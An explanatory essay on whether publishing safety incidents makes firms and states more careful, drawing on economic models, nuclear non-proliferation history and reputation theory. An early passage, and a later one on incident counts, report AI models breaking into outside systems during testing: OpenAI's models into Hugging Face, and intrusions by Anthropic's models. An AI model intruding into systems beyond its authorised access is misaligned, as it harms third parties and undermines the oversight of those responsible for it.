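# Does publishing safety incidents make firms and states more careful?

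## How publicity can deter risk-taking or reward it

Safety disclosure means telling the public about accidents, near accidents and broken safety rules, and naming the firm or government responsible. Regulators use it alongside inspections and fines, and some firms publish their own accidents voluntarily. The argument for it is that customers can buy elsewhere and workers can leave when they learn that a firm is careless, so managers who expect this have a reason to spend more on safety.

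Whether publicity deters risk-taking depends on what people conclude from news of an accident, and on whether the news comes out at all. People may conclude that the firm is careless, but they may also conclude that it has something powerful. A firm that fears publicity may also find it cheaper to hide accidents than to prevent them.

BP's 2010 oil spill killed 11 workers and released millions of gallons of oil into the sea. Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2020), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, found that in the following month margins at BP's filling stations fell by 2.9 cents a gallon and volumes by 4.2 percent. In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber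 capabilities", and said one reason for publishing early was that people needed to know what models could now do. An accident like this can also advertise an AI company's product by showing how capable it is, whereas an oil spill does nothing to advertise petrol.

### Terms

An *incident* is an event in which an activity or system causes harm or comes close to causing it. A *near miss* is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. A *violation* is conduct that breaks a safety rule or agreement, whether or not harm follows. For example, a factory with an unguarded machine is in violation even if nobody gets hurt.

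Regulators define accidents, incidents and near misses differently. According to Etienne (2010), in *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers*, French officials call an event an accident when physical effects such as heat or a blast do significant damage, and an incident when the damage is not significant. They judge significance case by case. They use "near miss" only for an accident that somebody or something stopped before it had any effect. Counts from two regimes are therefore rarely comparable without some adjustment.

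*Public disclosure* means publishing an account of an incident or violation that names the actor. *Confidential reporting* means reporting it to a regulator or neutral body that does not publish it under the actor's name.

Johnson (2017), in *Regulation by Shaming*, distinguishes two effects that publicity might have. It might make the actor whose violation became public more careful (*specific deterrence*), and it might make other actors more careful because they want to avoid the same treatment (*general deterrence*). General deterrence matters more in the long run because most firms are not in the news on any given day.

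### The choice to cut safety work

Suppose a firm can save an amount *g* by cutting some piece of safety work, say a round of tests. The cut raises the probability of an incident by *d*. If an incident happens, it enters the public record with probability *v*, its *visibility*. Publicity then costs the firm *L* in lost trade, less any reputational gain *B*. The firm will keep the safety work if

*d × v × (L − B) > g*

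When *g* is $10 million and *d* is 0.05, the net loss *L − B* must exceed $1 billion to deter the cut if one incident in five becomes public (*v* = 0.2), but only about $222 million if nine in ten do (*v* = 0.9). A firm that stood to lose $500 million would cut the tests in the first case, where the expected cost is $5 million, and keep them in the second, where it is $22.5 million. The argument for disclosure rules is that they raise *v*, so a smaller loss of trade is enough to deter the cut.

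The condition leaves out fines and damages, which a firm may have to pay even when an incident stays out of the news. Publicity has to be judged by what it adds to them. The condition also assumes that managers know roughly what *d*, *v* and *L* are. They often don't, so news about one firm can affect how careful others are, which is called general deterrence. A manager who reads about a competitor's violation may raise her estimate of *v*, or of the chance that an inspector will visit. Johnson suggests that the news may also simply remind her that the safety rules exist.

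She may also learn that little happened to the competitor. According to Johnson, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that US Environmental Protection Agency inspections that ended in a fine substantially reduced the violation rate across the state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. If publicity works similarly, publishing a violation that had no consequences for the violator will do little to deter others, and a long run of such reports could lead an industry to see violations as normal.

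Firms can also reduce *L* directly. Barrage and colleagues found that BP's "Beyond Petroleum" advertising campaign, which presented the company as green from 2000 to 2008, significantly dampened the price response to the spill. A firm can therefore buy part of its reputation for care through advertising, without taking more care.

### When an incident signals capability

*Reputation* is what an audience believes about an actor's type, given the actor's record. The type might be the actor's care, competence or resolve. *B* arises because one event can make the audience think the actor is less careful but more competent and resolute.

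If *B* is larger than *L*, the left side of the condition is negative and greater visibility encourages risk-taking. For example, if *d* is still 0.05 and an incident costs the firm $100 million in trade but brings in $300 million of new investment, cutting safety work earns the firm an expected $2 million at *v* = 0.2 and $9 million at *v* = 0.9, on top of the money it saves. Such a firm would cut the tests even if doing so saved nothing, and a rule that made incidents more visible would make it more reckless. If *B* is positive but smaller than *L*, publicity still deters the firm, but less than the lost trade alone would.

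Several people saw OpenAI's announcement of the incident as partly an advertisement for its technology. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argued in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* that the company was explicitly saying its technology is dangerous, and implicitly saying it is powerful and deserves large investments and a privileged regulatory status. Heather Ceylan, the chief information security officer of the software company Box, wrote, according to SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI got to show off a frightening capability "while playing the responsible adult who contained it". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for regulation of technology companies, said in The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) that nobody would marvel at the chemistry if a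 chemical company announced that an especially potent product had eaten through its container.

These opinions about a press release don't measure any gain, and they can lead people to dismiss a real accident as a publicity stunt. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, complained that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied. Whether OpenAI meant to advertise makes no difference to the model, because *B* depends on what investors, customers and officials do after reading the news. A firm can gain *B* even from an accident that horrified its own staff.

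### Who does the punishing

*L* and *B* are sums over an *audience*: the people who see a disclosure and can reward or punish the actor.

| Audience | Against the actor | In its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buy elsewhere or pay less | Buy a product that looks more capable |
| Workers | Quit, stay away, or ask for higher pay to cover the risk | Join a firm that seems to be ahead |
| Investors | Sell, or charge more for capital | Put in more money |
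| Regulators | Inspect, fine, suspend operations | Grant special status or a lighter touch |
| Rivals | Use the incident to win contracts | Back away from a stronger competitor |

For a state, allies and treaty partners take the place of customers, and the possible gain is a name for resolve.

The table may leave out the people an incident hurts. *Third-party harm* is harm to people who are not customers, workers or investors of the firm that caused it, such as residents of a town downstream of a factory. They can sue or complain to a regulator, but they have no business with the firm to withdraw. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated an earlier study of how firms' share prices respond when their environmental violations come to light, and extended it with newer data. Prices fell, but the reputational penalty was insignificant on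 average in both periods. Where *L* is close to zero, raising *v* from 0.2 to 0.9 barely changes their product.

### Reporting, concealing and not looking

So far *v* has been a fact about the firm's surroundings. In practice the firm controls a good part of it.

When an incident has happened and only the firm knows, the firm can report it or conceal it. If it reports and the report becomes public, it bears the net loss *N = L − B*. If it conceals the incident, word may still get out with probability *q*, and the firm then bears *N* plus a penalty *P* for the concealment. Concealment has the lower expected loss whenever *N > q × (N + P)*. With a net loss of $1,000 million, the penalty would have to exceed $4,000 million to make reporting the better choice if *q* = 0.2, or about $111 million if *q* = 0.9. For a given *q*, *P* has to grow in proportion to *N*, because a larger net loss gives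 the firm more reason to conceal an incident as well as more reason to prevent one.

Actual penalties can be tiny by comparison. In France, failure to report is a crime with a minimum fine of €1,500, and Etienne mentions that a court fined the oil company Total €2,000 for not reporting a spill from one of its refineries. When fines are this small, nearly all the pressure to report must come from *q*, the chance that somebody finds out anyway, and the French figures seem to fit this. Of 135 chemical industry events entered in the national database in 2006, 108 were very likely visible to outsiders because they involved, for example, a fire, an explosion or dead fish in a coloured river. Events that outsiders can't see should account for far more than the remaining 27, since safety researchers generally expect near misses and minor failures to outnumber serious accidents.

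Etienne also observed one case of non-reporting unusually closely. The chemical plant he studied had gone 15 years without a formal notice or penalty and about 20 without a recorded incident, and its inspectors praised its openness. Then a stirring device in a reaction vessel failed twice, once in a power cut and once through a software fault, and each time the reaction ran out of control. The backup equipment worked, and only a little gas escaped. Managers logged both events, told the parent company and asked outside researchers for help with the design, but they did not tell the inspectorate.

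The plant's safety manager said that reporting such events was "not in our culture", and pointed to a sister plant where an inspector had halted production after a report. However, that halt happened after the silence it was meant to explain. Etienne infers that the managers also wanted to protect the plant's image as a very safe place. Some of the staff took the two failures as proof of how strong the safety system was, so a near miss can signal capability even inside the firm that had it. Etienne could not tell how much each motive mattered, and one plant is little evidence of how common such silences are. But these managers were hiding the events from a regulator, so keeping a report out of the newspapers would not by itself have removed the fear of a shutdown.

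A survey of France's most hazardous chemical plants suggests that hesitation to report incidents is widespread, though only 32 percent of the 240 plants answered. Asked what they would do after an incident, 7.9 percent of respondents said they would report it at once, 5.3 percent said they would not report it, and 86.8 percent said they would assess it internally before deciding.

A firm can also avoid bad news about its product by not testing it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model a firm that can pay to find out how dangerous its product is. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Buyers are only somewhat suspicious of a firm that publishes nothing, because it may not have tested. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests must publish whatever it finds, but a firm that doesn't test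 has nothing to publish, and buyers treat its product as average.

In an invented example, a product is equally likely to be safe, with a profit of 100, or dangerous, with a profit of 20. A product of unknown risk earns 50. Under the mandatory rule, testing yields 60 on average, which is 10 more than not testing. Under the voluntary rule, suspicion lowers a silent firm's profit to, say, 45. A firm that tests earns 100 if the result is good and, by staying silent, 45 if it is bad. That averages 72.5, which is 27.5 more than not testing. A firm would therefore run a test that costs 20 under the voluntary rule but not under the mandatory one.

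Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, depending on whether the extra testing that voluntary disclosure encourages outweighs the bad news it lets firms suppress. Mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could perfectly control what firms investigate. In practice, its control is incomplete. US rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. The two rules have the same effect under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product does however careful it was, because buyers who expect full compensation don't need the information.

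Their model concerns product tests and buyers, but the same incentive applies to monitoring. Firms use alarms, logs and audits to find incidents, and if every incident they find is published, they have a reason to monitor less.

### Recorded and true incidents

A firm's published incident count can fall while the firm becomes more dangerous, because the count equals the true number of incidents, times the share the firm notices, times the share of those it reports. For example, a firm that has 100 incidents a year, notices 80 percent of them and reports 75 percent of those it notices would publish 60. If a publicity rule then led the firm to monitor and report less, those shares might fall to 60 and 50 percent. Even if the true number rose to 110, the firm would publish only 33 incidents, 45 percent fewer than before.

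An incident count can also mislead by rising when people look harder for incidents, as happened in 2026. The blogger thezvi reports in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that Anthropic found intrusions by its own models only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check. In *What Also Happened*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's wider review of its models' activity led it to notify "dozens of third parties".

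So a rise or fall in self-reported incidents is poor evidence of a change in safety. Outcomes that somebody else records, and that the firm cannot easily hide, are much better evidence. Deaths are one example, since two British reviews that Etienne cites found that employers under-reported most kinds of event except fatalities. But deaths are rare, which makes it hard to see a change in any one firm. Inspectors' findings are more numerous, and they are good evidence as long as inspectors pick workplaces for reasons unconnected with the publicity.

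A comparison group matters just as much, because US workplace injury rates have been falling for decades and almost any policy will look good in a simple before-and-after chart. Regulators also tend to publicise firms at their worst moment, and many of those firms would have improved anyway. Johnson avoided both problems by comparing workplaces whose penalties fell just above or just below the cutoff at which the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), issued press releases about violations. These workplaces should be much alike in everything except the publicity. Inspectors, rather than employers, recorded the violations he counted afterwards.

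## Public records of violations between rival groups and states

Publicising a violation between rival groups or states can cause new violations, even when it hurts the first violator. A government that learns of a neighbour's secret weapons programme may start one of its own, and a group that hears of a failed peace offer may decide to strike before the other side does. A firm weighing lost trade against savings on safety doesn't face this kind of response, because customers who learn of an accident may leave but won't start neglecting safety themselves.

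### Two groups that distrust each other

In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) model repeated meetings between members of two groups. Each period has one meeting, between a young person from one side and an old person from the other, who decide simultaneously whether to keep the peace or fight. In the next period, the young person, now old, meets somebody young from the opposing group and then leaves the game.

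Each group is either normal or bad, and its type never changes. Members of a bad group always fight. Members of a normal group prefer peace only if the other side keeps it too. People know their own group's type but not the other's. A normal player's payoffs are as follows.

| | The other keeps the peace | The other fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the peace** | 1 | −*l* |
| **Fight** | *g* | 0 |

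Here *l* is the harm from being caught off guard, and *g*, which earlier stood for a firm's savings, is now the gain from striking first. Since *g* is between 0 and 1, a normal player who was sure the other side would keep the peace would keep it too. If she was sure the other side would fight, she would also fight, because 0 is better than −*l*.

Usually she is sure of neither. Suppose she thinks the other side will keep the peace with probability *p*. Keeping the peace then earns her *p* − (1 − *p*)*l* on average, and fighting earns her *pg*. The two are equal when *p*(1 + *l* − *g*) = *l*, so she keeps the peace only if

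*p* ≥ *l* / (1 + *l* − *g*)

With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, the cutoff is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If she puts the chance of peace at 60 percent, keeping the peace earns her 0.2 and fighting earns her 0.3, so she attacks even though she thinks the other side is probably peaceful. The cutoff rises to 0.89 when *l* = 4, because being caught off guard is then worse.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov take the model in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Cycles of Conflict* (2014) and add the possibility that the two sides talk before they meet. In the model, people know about the past only from what they saw the other side do when they were young, and with a small probability *ε* they saw it wrongly. An old person who remembers a fight thinks it more likely that the other group is bad, so she fights. The young person she meets remembers that and fights when he is old. Two normal groups can therefore fight for generations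 after one person mistakes peace for an attack.

### A private offer of peace

In the extended model, an old person can privately send the young person a reassuring message before they act. Sending it lowers the sender's payoff by *k*. Every sender, normal or bad, would like the other side to lower its guard, so without this penalty everybody would send the most reassuring message and nobody would believe it.

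Bad senders sometimes send the message even at some loss to themselves, because they gain from attacking someone who trusts them. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov look for an equilibrium, where nobody would gain by changing only their own behaviour. In the one they find, bad senders imitate normal ones just often enough to leave the receiver undecided. With a cutoff of two thirds, that happens when two of every three messages come from normal senders. If bad senders imitated more often, receivers would ignore the message and sending it would be pointless.

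In this equilibrium, only old people who remember a fight send the message, and only some of the time. Without messages, a meeting with such a person always ends in conflict. For example, if she sends the message in 60 percent of meetings, keeps the peace afterwards, and meets normal receivers who respond peacefully to 80 percent of messages, then 48 percent of these meetings end in peace.

In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, a conflict continues until a young person mistakes a fight for peace and so grows old without a grievance. This happens with probability *ε* in each period, so the average conflict lasts 1/*ε* periods, or 10 periods if people misperceive one meeting in ten. They argue that private messages don't change this length, because nobody outside a meeting learns that a message was sent, so the next generation has no more information than before. They also argue that the conflicts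 that still break out are those in which the sender would fight whatever message she sent.

The paper is a preprint, and these proofs have gaps. Conflict starts less often only if sending the message requires a large enough sacrifice that normal senders keep the peace afterwards. The result about duration assumes a small sacrifice, after which every sender fights. But a receiver who knows this should fight too, by the cutoff above, and then nobody would make the sacrifice. If the sacrifice is large, someone can also use the message to end a conflict already under way, so private messages should shorten conflicts as well as prevent some of them.

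The proof that only people who remember a fight send messages also appears to have an inequality the wrong way round. Someone with peaceful memories has more to gain from sending a message than someone who remembers a fight, because she is more likely to be facing a normal receiver. The results are safer to read as conjectures about how reassurance might work than as theorems.

### When the offer leaks

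Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then suppose that a message sometimes leaks. The public learns that one side paid to make a peace offer and, after the meeting, what both sides did. The record shows a success if both kept the peace and a failure otherwise. Everyone in later generations can see the latest entry. Fights that weren't preceded by an offer never enter the record.

After a public success, both groups can keep the peace permanently. Bad groups never keep the peace, so a single success proves that both groups are normal. After a public failure, both groups may fight permanently, even if neither is bad. If each side expects the other to fight, fighting is the best response, and each generation sees its expectation confirmed.

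Both outcomes are possible with the same payoffs and costs, and with any chance of a leak above zero. The model therefore can't predict which one two groups will reach, because that depends on how people expect others to respond to the record.

According to Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, a failure that leaks during a conflict also prolongs it, because receivers stop responding to further offers. Their proof again assumes that the sender gives up little by sending a message, so it has the same gap. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the proof. If a public failure leads people to ignore later offers, a conflict that a private offer might have ended will continue. If people forget the record with some probability in each period, the groups are stuck only until that happens, which suggests that letting old records expire could help.

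Gyarmathy and Lukyanov recommend public pledges where institutions can persuade people to treat one success as the start of a lasting peace, and private channels elsewhere. Research on diplomacy gives some support to each. One tradition holds that a public threat is credible because a leader who backs down in public suffers politically. But Katagiri and Min (2019), whom Gyarmathy and Lukyanov cite, studied documents from the Berlin Crisis and found that elites often considered private statements more credible than public ones.

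In this model, news of a failed reconciliation leaks. The result applies to accident reports only by analogy, and the analogy works best when an incident involves a broken promise. Suppose two states agree to stop a dangerous kind of experiment, and one has an accident while secretly continuing it. Officials who took no part in the original talks will know about the accident, and they may reject the next agreement for that reason, even if the government that cheated has since lost power.

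The analogy is poor for an ordinary accident. Nobody in the model can choose how much care to take, and bad groups never change, so publicity can't deter anyone. Models of firms and technology races include that choice. Customers who distrust an oil company can also buy their petrol elsewhere, and they don't have to worry that it will attack them first. And distrust between two normal groups only does harm, whereas distrust of a careless firm gives it a reason to improve.

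### Fighting to look tough

A public failure hurts both groups in that model. Economists have long studied situations where an actor wants others to know that it fights. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) consider a monopolist, such as a chain store, that faces potential competitors one after another. Each competitor decides whether to enter the market. If it does, the monopolist can fight, for example with a price war, or give way.

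The monopolist loses 1 if it fights a competitor that enters, earns 0 if it gives way, and earns more than 1 if the competitor stays out. A competitor that enters gains *b* if the monopolist gives way and loses 1 − *b* if the monopolist fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. A competitor that stays out earns 0.

If everybody knows these payoffs, the monopolist never fights. It has no reason to fight the last competitor, because there are no later ones to deter. The last competitor will therefore enter whatever happened before, which removes the reason to fight the one before it, and so on back to the first. The economist Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because it contradicts the common-sense view that an early fight should scare off later competitors.

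Kreps and Wilson resolve the paradox by adding a small doubt. Suppose competitors think there is a one in ten chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. An ordinary monopolist will now fight early on, because giving way once would prove that it doesn't enjoy fighting, and every later competitor would enter. Competitors foresee this and stay out. With *b* = 0.5, all but the last three stay out, however many there are. If there were 100 competitors, 97 would stay out, although each thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the monopolist doesn't enjoy fighting.

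This works only because competitors can see what the monopolist did before. A secret fight would cost the monopolist just as much but deter no one. In the terms used earlier for firms, the gain *B* comes entirely from publicity. Kreps and Wilson also consider a case in which a single competitor can try to enter many times, so both it and the monopolist have a reputation to protect. Each may then keep fighting at a loss in the hope that the other will give up first.

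Silverman's *Street Crime and Street Culture* (2002) uses the same idea to explain violence in poor neighbourhoods. A few people in his model gain from attacking a victim who doesn't resist. Others, whom he calls "decent", a term from the sociologist Elijah Anderson's studies of Philadelphia, lose from any fight they take part in. Some people are incapable of violence. People meet in random pairs, and the neighbourhood hears about violence only if both people fight, and then with probability *ρ*.

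Without reputations, decent people never fight. When reputations matter, a decent person may fight so that others think he is dangerous and leave him alone, provided the fight would harm him little enough or he expects enough deference afterwards. As a result, many more people may be violent than gain directly from violence. A decent person also has more reason to fight someone who looks dangerous than someone who looks weak, because the neighbourhood won't hear about the confrontation if the opponent is passive.

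Silverman thinks this could explain why people commit some violent crimes in front of witnesses. He cites a US Justice Department figure that 54 percent of violent crimes happen in daylight. This is weak evidence, since people meet more often during the day, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that violent people mainly want to avoid being seen.

Public knowledge of who is violent also prevents some fights. People can give way to someone they know is dangerous, and two people with such reputations will sometimes avoid each other. Silverman (2004), the published version of the paper, concludes that the harm outweighs this benefit when people who gain nothing directly from crime commit it to build a reputation.

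These models fit deliberate violations much better than accidents. A government might openly break an arms agreement so that its rivals take its threats seriously, but it is very unlikely to cause a reactor accident for that reason. Disclosure rules that treat all incidents alike may therefore deter careless actors but help aggressive ones publicize their violations.

### Nuclear programmes that the United States hid

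Carnegie and Carson (2018) argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing a state's secret nuclear programme can weaken the rule against such programmes in two ways. Through what they call the pessimism mechanism, other states may learn that violations are more common than they thought, and so expect less disgrace if they commit one themselves. Through the threat mechanism, a neighbour or enemy learns that it is in danger and arms itself in response.

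Pessimism about whether others will follow a rule can spread even to states that the violator could never threaten, but only if the violation comes as some surprise. A government that already assumes everybody cheats learns little from one more case. The effect is also likely to be strongest when a rule is new and few states have committed to it. Carnegie and Carson cite similar results for individuals. Studies of drinking and tax reporting have found that people may become more likely to break a law when they learn how many others break it.

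In one formal model, an enforcer such as the United States has better intelligence than other states, and when it catches a violator, it can publish the evidence or hide it. It should hide the evidence only if the violator won't stop and other states would probably follow its example. If publicity and punishment would make the violator stop, the enforcer should publish, since other states will then have nothing to react to. It should also publish if the violator won't stop but no other state would follow, because hidden evidence may come out and embarrass the enforcer.

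To test this, Carnegie and Carson looked for secret nuclear weapons programmes active after 1967, around when states negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They included only programmes that the state had not revealed through a test or an announcement, and found 13 cases, counting Iraq before and after 1990 separately. They used declassified intelligence reports, cables and policy memos, supplemented with histories, to judge what US officials expected to happen, and compared this with what the United States did.

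| What US officials expected | Programmes | US policy |
|---|---|---|
| The state would stop under pressure | Algeria, Libya, North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea | Publicise |
| It would not stop, but others were unlikely to follow | Brazil, Argentina | Publicise |
| It would not stop, and others were likely to follow | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 | Hide |

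All 13 cases fit the theory, although Carnegie and Carson concede that the United States had other reasons to hide Pakistan's programme as well.

Carnegie and Carson found the most direct evidence in the files on Israel. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon, and Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought that no Israeli prime minister could give it up. That July he told Nixon that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Officials worried that if Israel's capability became known, Egypt and Syria would ask the Soviet Union for nuclear protection. In a memo, the State Department also warned that other countries able to build a bomb would then be less likely to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. So officials feared both mechanisms that Carnegie and Carson describe.

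In September 1969 Nixon and Israeli prime minister Golda Meir agreed to keep Israel's nuclear programme secret. Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one, and Nixon probably promised in return not to press it to disarm. US officials knew that news would leak, but they hoped enough doubt would remain to delay other countries' programmes by five to ten years.

South Korea's programme, which US officials detected in 1975, could also have set off a reaction among its neighbours. But South Korea depended on the United States for trade, loans and military protection, and US officials expected it to give in. They consulted the countries that might sell it nuclear equipment, leaked the story to newspapers, and threatened to cut $225 million a year in military aid. In January 1976, South Korea suspended talks about a reprocessing plant, which can extract plutonium for bombs.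 That December, it suspended the whole weapons programme.

US pressure on Brazil failed, and it angered both Brazil and Argentina so much that they began to cooperate on nuclear technology. Exposure did not start an arms race between them because they had been talking for years and neither believed that the other meant to build a bomb. Brazil dismantled its programme in 1990.

In a classified 1985 review, US intelligence analysts wrote that the rule against developing nuclear weapons might become psychologically harder to break the longer nobody openly broke it. They also thought that US efforts to avoid visible violations had limited the damage from the programmes that went ahead. Because the review was classified, it is better evidence of what they believed than a public speech would be.

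But officials' beliefs may have been wrong. In the 13 cases, the United States never announced a programme that it thought was both unstoppable and likely to be copied, so we cannot tell whether officials' fears would have come true. Carnegie and Carson coded the cases by expectations, accurate or not. For example, they list North Korea as likely to comply, but it went on to build nuclear weapons.

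In July 1970 the *New York Times* reported that the US government assumed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one, and that officials were worried about the effect on India, Japan and Sweden. The report was the closest thing to a test of how an official announcement would have affected other states, though an unintended one. Japan and Sweden never built a bomb. India did, but it had other reasons to want one. A newspaper story that neither government confirmed would also have alarmed other states less than an official announcement, so the episode is weak evidence of what one would have done.

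Officials may also have written memos about proliferation to justify a policy they favoured for other reasons, such as protecting an ally. Carnegie and Carson reply that India and Iraq were not US allies and that relations with Pakistan and South Africa changed repeatedly. They also doubt that the United States hid programmes to avoid looking weak, because it publicised those of Brazil and Argentina without expecting to stop them. These answers are reasonable, but it is difficult to rule out mixed motives with only five hidden programmes. Carnegie and Carson left out Yugoslavia because key documents remain classified.

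They also define publicity broadly enough to include telling other governments in private, which is much of what the United States did about South Korea. That case is therefore evidence that sharing information with the right people can stop a violation, especially alongside threats to cut aid. It is weaker evidence that releasing the information to everybody would work.

### When monitoring builds trust

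Most scholars of international institutions have taken a more favourable view of exposure. Robert Keohane argued in the 1980s that governments often want to cooperate but fear that others will cheat. In his account, monitoring reassures them that they will discover cheating in time to respond. It also lets states earn reputations for keeping agreements and helps them coordinate punishments.

Research on human rights provides evidence for this view. In their review of it, Carnegie and Carson report that studies typically find that public condemnation leads governments to comply, with Hafner-Burton (2008) as an exception. These findings may differ less from those on nuclear weapons than they appear to. A government that tortures its own citizens usually poses no military danger to its neighbours, so exposing the torture doesn't give them a reason to do the same in self-defence.

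Whether monitoring helps also depends on how much the parties already trust each other. Carnegie and Carson argue that monitoring can do harm when states would cooperate without further information, because news of a violation may end that cooperation. The payoffs from Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, with *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, can illustrate this. Suppose that before a state decides what to do, a monitor truthfully tells it whether its rival is complying.

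| Chance that the rival complies | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | Always cooperates, earns 0.6 on average | Cooperates 80 percent of the time, earns 0.8 |
| 50 percent | Never cooperates, earns 0.25 on average | Cooperates 50 percent of the time, earns 0.5 |

With a monitor, the trusting state cooperates less often and the distrustful one more often. Both benefit from the information, because the trusting state avoids being caught off guard and the distrustful one no longer misses the chance to cooperate with a rival that complies. So a state may reasonably want to know about every violation, even if the agreement would last longer without that knowledge. The example treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. If the rival complies more often because it expects its violations to be caught, which is the main hope behind monitoring, even the trusting state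 might cooperate more.

Concealment can also destroy the trust it is supposed to protect. If states know that the enforcer hides some violations, they can't take its silence as a sign that there are none, and they may arm themselves against programmes that don't exist. The enforcer can't easily commit to revealing everything, because it will be tempted to hide any violation it can't stop.

In the 1980s, the United States kept quiet about Iraq's nuclear programme. Other countries discovered how far Iraq had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments then gave more powers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Carnegie and Carson think it plausible that they did so partly because the United States had concealed the programme.

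### Keeping the informant's secrets

Governments sometimes want to report a violation but fear revealing how they found out. Publishing a satellite photograph, for example, shows the violator what the satellite can see. According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, Bosnian Serbs destroyed mass graves after Germany released surveillance photographs of the graves.

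Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Secrets in Global Governance*, argue that an international organisation can get around this problem if it can keep such material secret and still act on it. They collected data on how 106 international organisations handle sensitive information, interviewed officials, and studied archives on nuclear weapons, trade, war crimes and foreign investment. They conclude that organisations with good confidentiality systems receive more information about violations and can do more to enforce the rules.

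The IAEA is one of Carnegie and Carson's main examples. Until the early 1990s it mostly checked what its members declared. After Iraq's nuclear programme was discovered, it began to accept intelligence from members about one another, and it later used US intelligence to insist on visiting more sites in Iran. In their 2019 article *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson found that members shared more intelligence once the agency could protect it better, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The fall is harder to attribute to confidentiality than the increase in sharing is, because the Cold War ended and the agency gained wider inspection powers in the same period.

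In this arrangement, the agency keeps only the source of its information secret. It can still confront the violator, demand an inspection and publish what it finds. The results therefore don't show that regulators should keep violators' names out of the public record. They also aren't direct evidence about confidential reporting in aviation, which encourages people to report their own mistakes.

Secrecy also gives power to whoever supplies the secrets. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements, but warns that it creates risks for both inspectors and intelligence agencies. In 2012, for instance, somebody leaked a document about Iran's nuclear work to the Associated Press, which attributed the leak to officials from a country that wanted to strengthen the case against Iran's programme. The Carnegie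 Endowment (2012), a think tank, took the episode as a warning that the IAEA must handle governments' allegations with care. The United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country does, and according to *Briefly Noted* this has led the agency to look harder at states such as Iran than at US allies such as Pakistan.

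## Models of risk-taking when failures become visible

Unlike the groups in Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model of conflict, a firm can choose how much risk to take. Lukyanov (2025) argues in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* that a firm may take more risk, rather than less, if it expects people to hear about its failures.

Lukyanov's main example, from science, is of two laboratories that run the same study and find no effect. One shelves the result, while the other publishes it because it had arranged a Registered Report, in which a journal accepts a study before the results are known. Lukyanov argues that scientists will take on more risky projects if their failures are published and so count as work. In an appendix, he extends the argument to companies that must disclose security breaches.

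### When unrecorded work is worth nothing

In the model, a firm is either competent or not. The audience doesn't know which, and the firm's reputation, *r*, is the probability the audience assigns to the firm being competent. The firm chooses between a risky option, such as shipping a new product quickly, and a safe one, such as continuing to sell the old product. Competent firms succeed with the risky option more often than incompetent ones. In the simplest case, the safe option works equally well for all firms, so the audience learns nothing about competence from it.

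The payoff from the risky option is

*U* = *p* × *v*₁ × *W*(*r*₁) + (1 − *p*) × *v*₀ × *W*(*r*₀)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *v*₁ is the probability that a success enters the public record, and *v*₀ is the probability that a failure does. The firm's reputation becomes *r*₁ after a recorded success and *r*₀ after a recorded failure, and *W* is the value of a given reputation to the firm. Lukyanov leaves out sales, savings and fines to isolate the effect of reputation.

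Suppose a firm has a reputation of 0.8, and the risky option succeeds 90 percent of the time for competent firms and 60 percent of the time for incompetent ones. Out of 100 such firms, 80 are competent, and 8 of those fail. Of the 20 incompetent firms, 8 also fail. Half of the firms that fail are therefore competent, so a recorded failure lowers a firm's reputation to 0.5. Of the 84 firms that succeed, 72 are competent, so a recorded success raises a firm's reputation to about 0.86.

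Lukyanov first shows that concern for reputation doesn't automatically make firms cautious. Suppose that every outcome is visible and that the value of a reputation equals the reputation itself, so *W*(0.8) = 0.8. The risky option then has an expected value of 0.84 × 0.857 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as the safe option, because the likely small gain and the unlikely large loss cancel out.

Expected gains and losses in reputation no longer cancel out when some changes in reputation matter more than others. If customers buy only from firms with a reputation above 0.85, a firm at 0.8 has no customers to lose and an 84 percent chance of winning some, so it should gamble. If they buy from any firm above 0.75, the same firm already has its customers and can only lose them by gambling.

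Lukyanov slightly misstates this part of the result. He claims that if top reputations are disproportionately valuable, risk becomes more attractive as a firm's reputation rises, but he proves only that risk is attractive to such a firm. For example, if a reputation's value is its square, the advantage of the risky option falls from 0.017 at a reputation of 0.8 to 0.006 at 0.9, because one more outcome hardly changes people's opinion of a firm they already trust.

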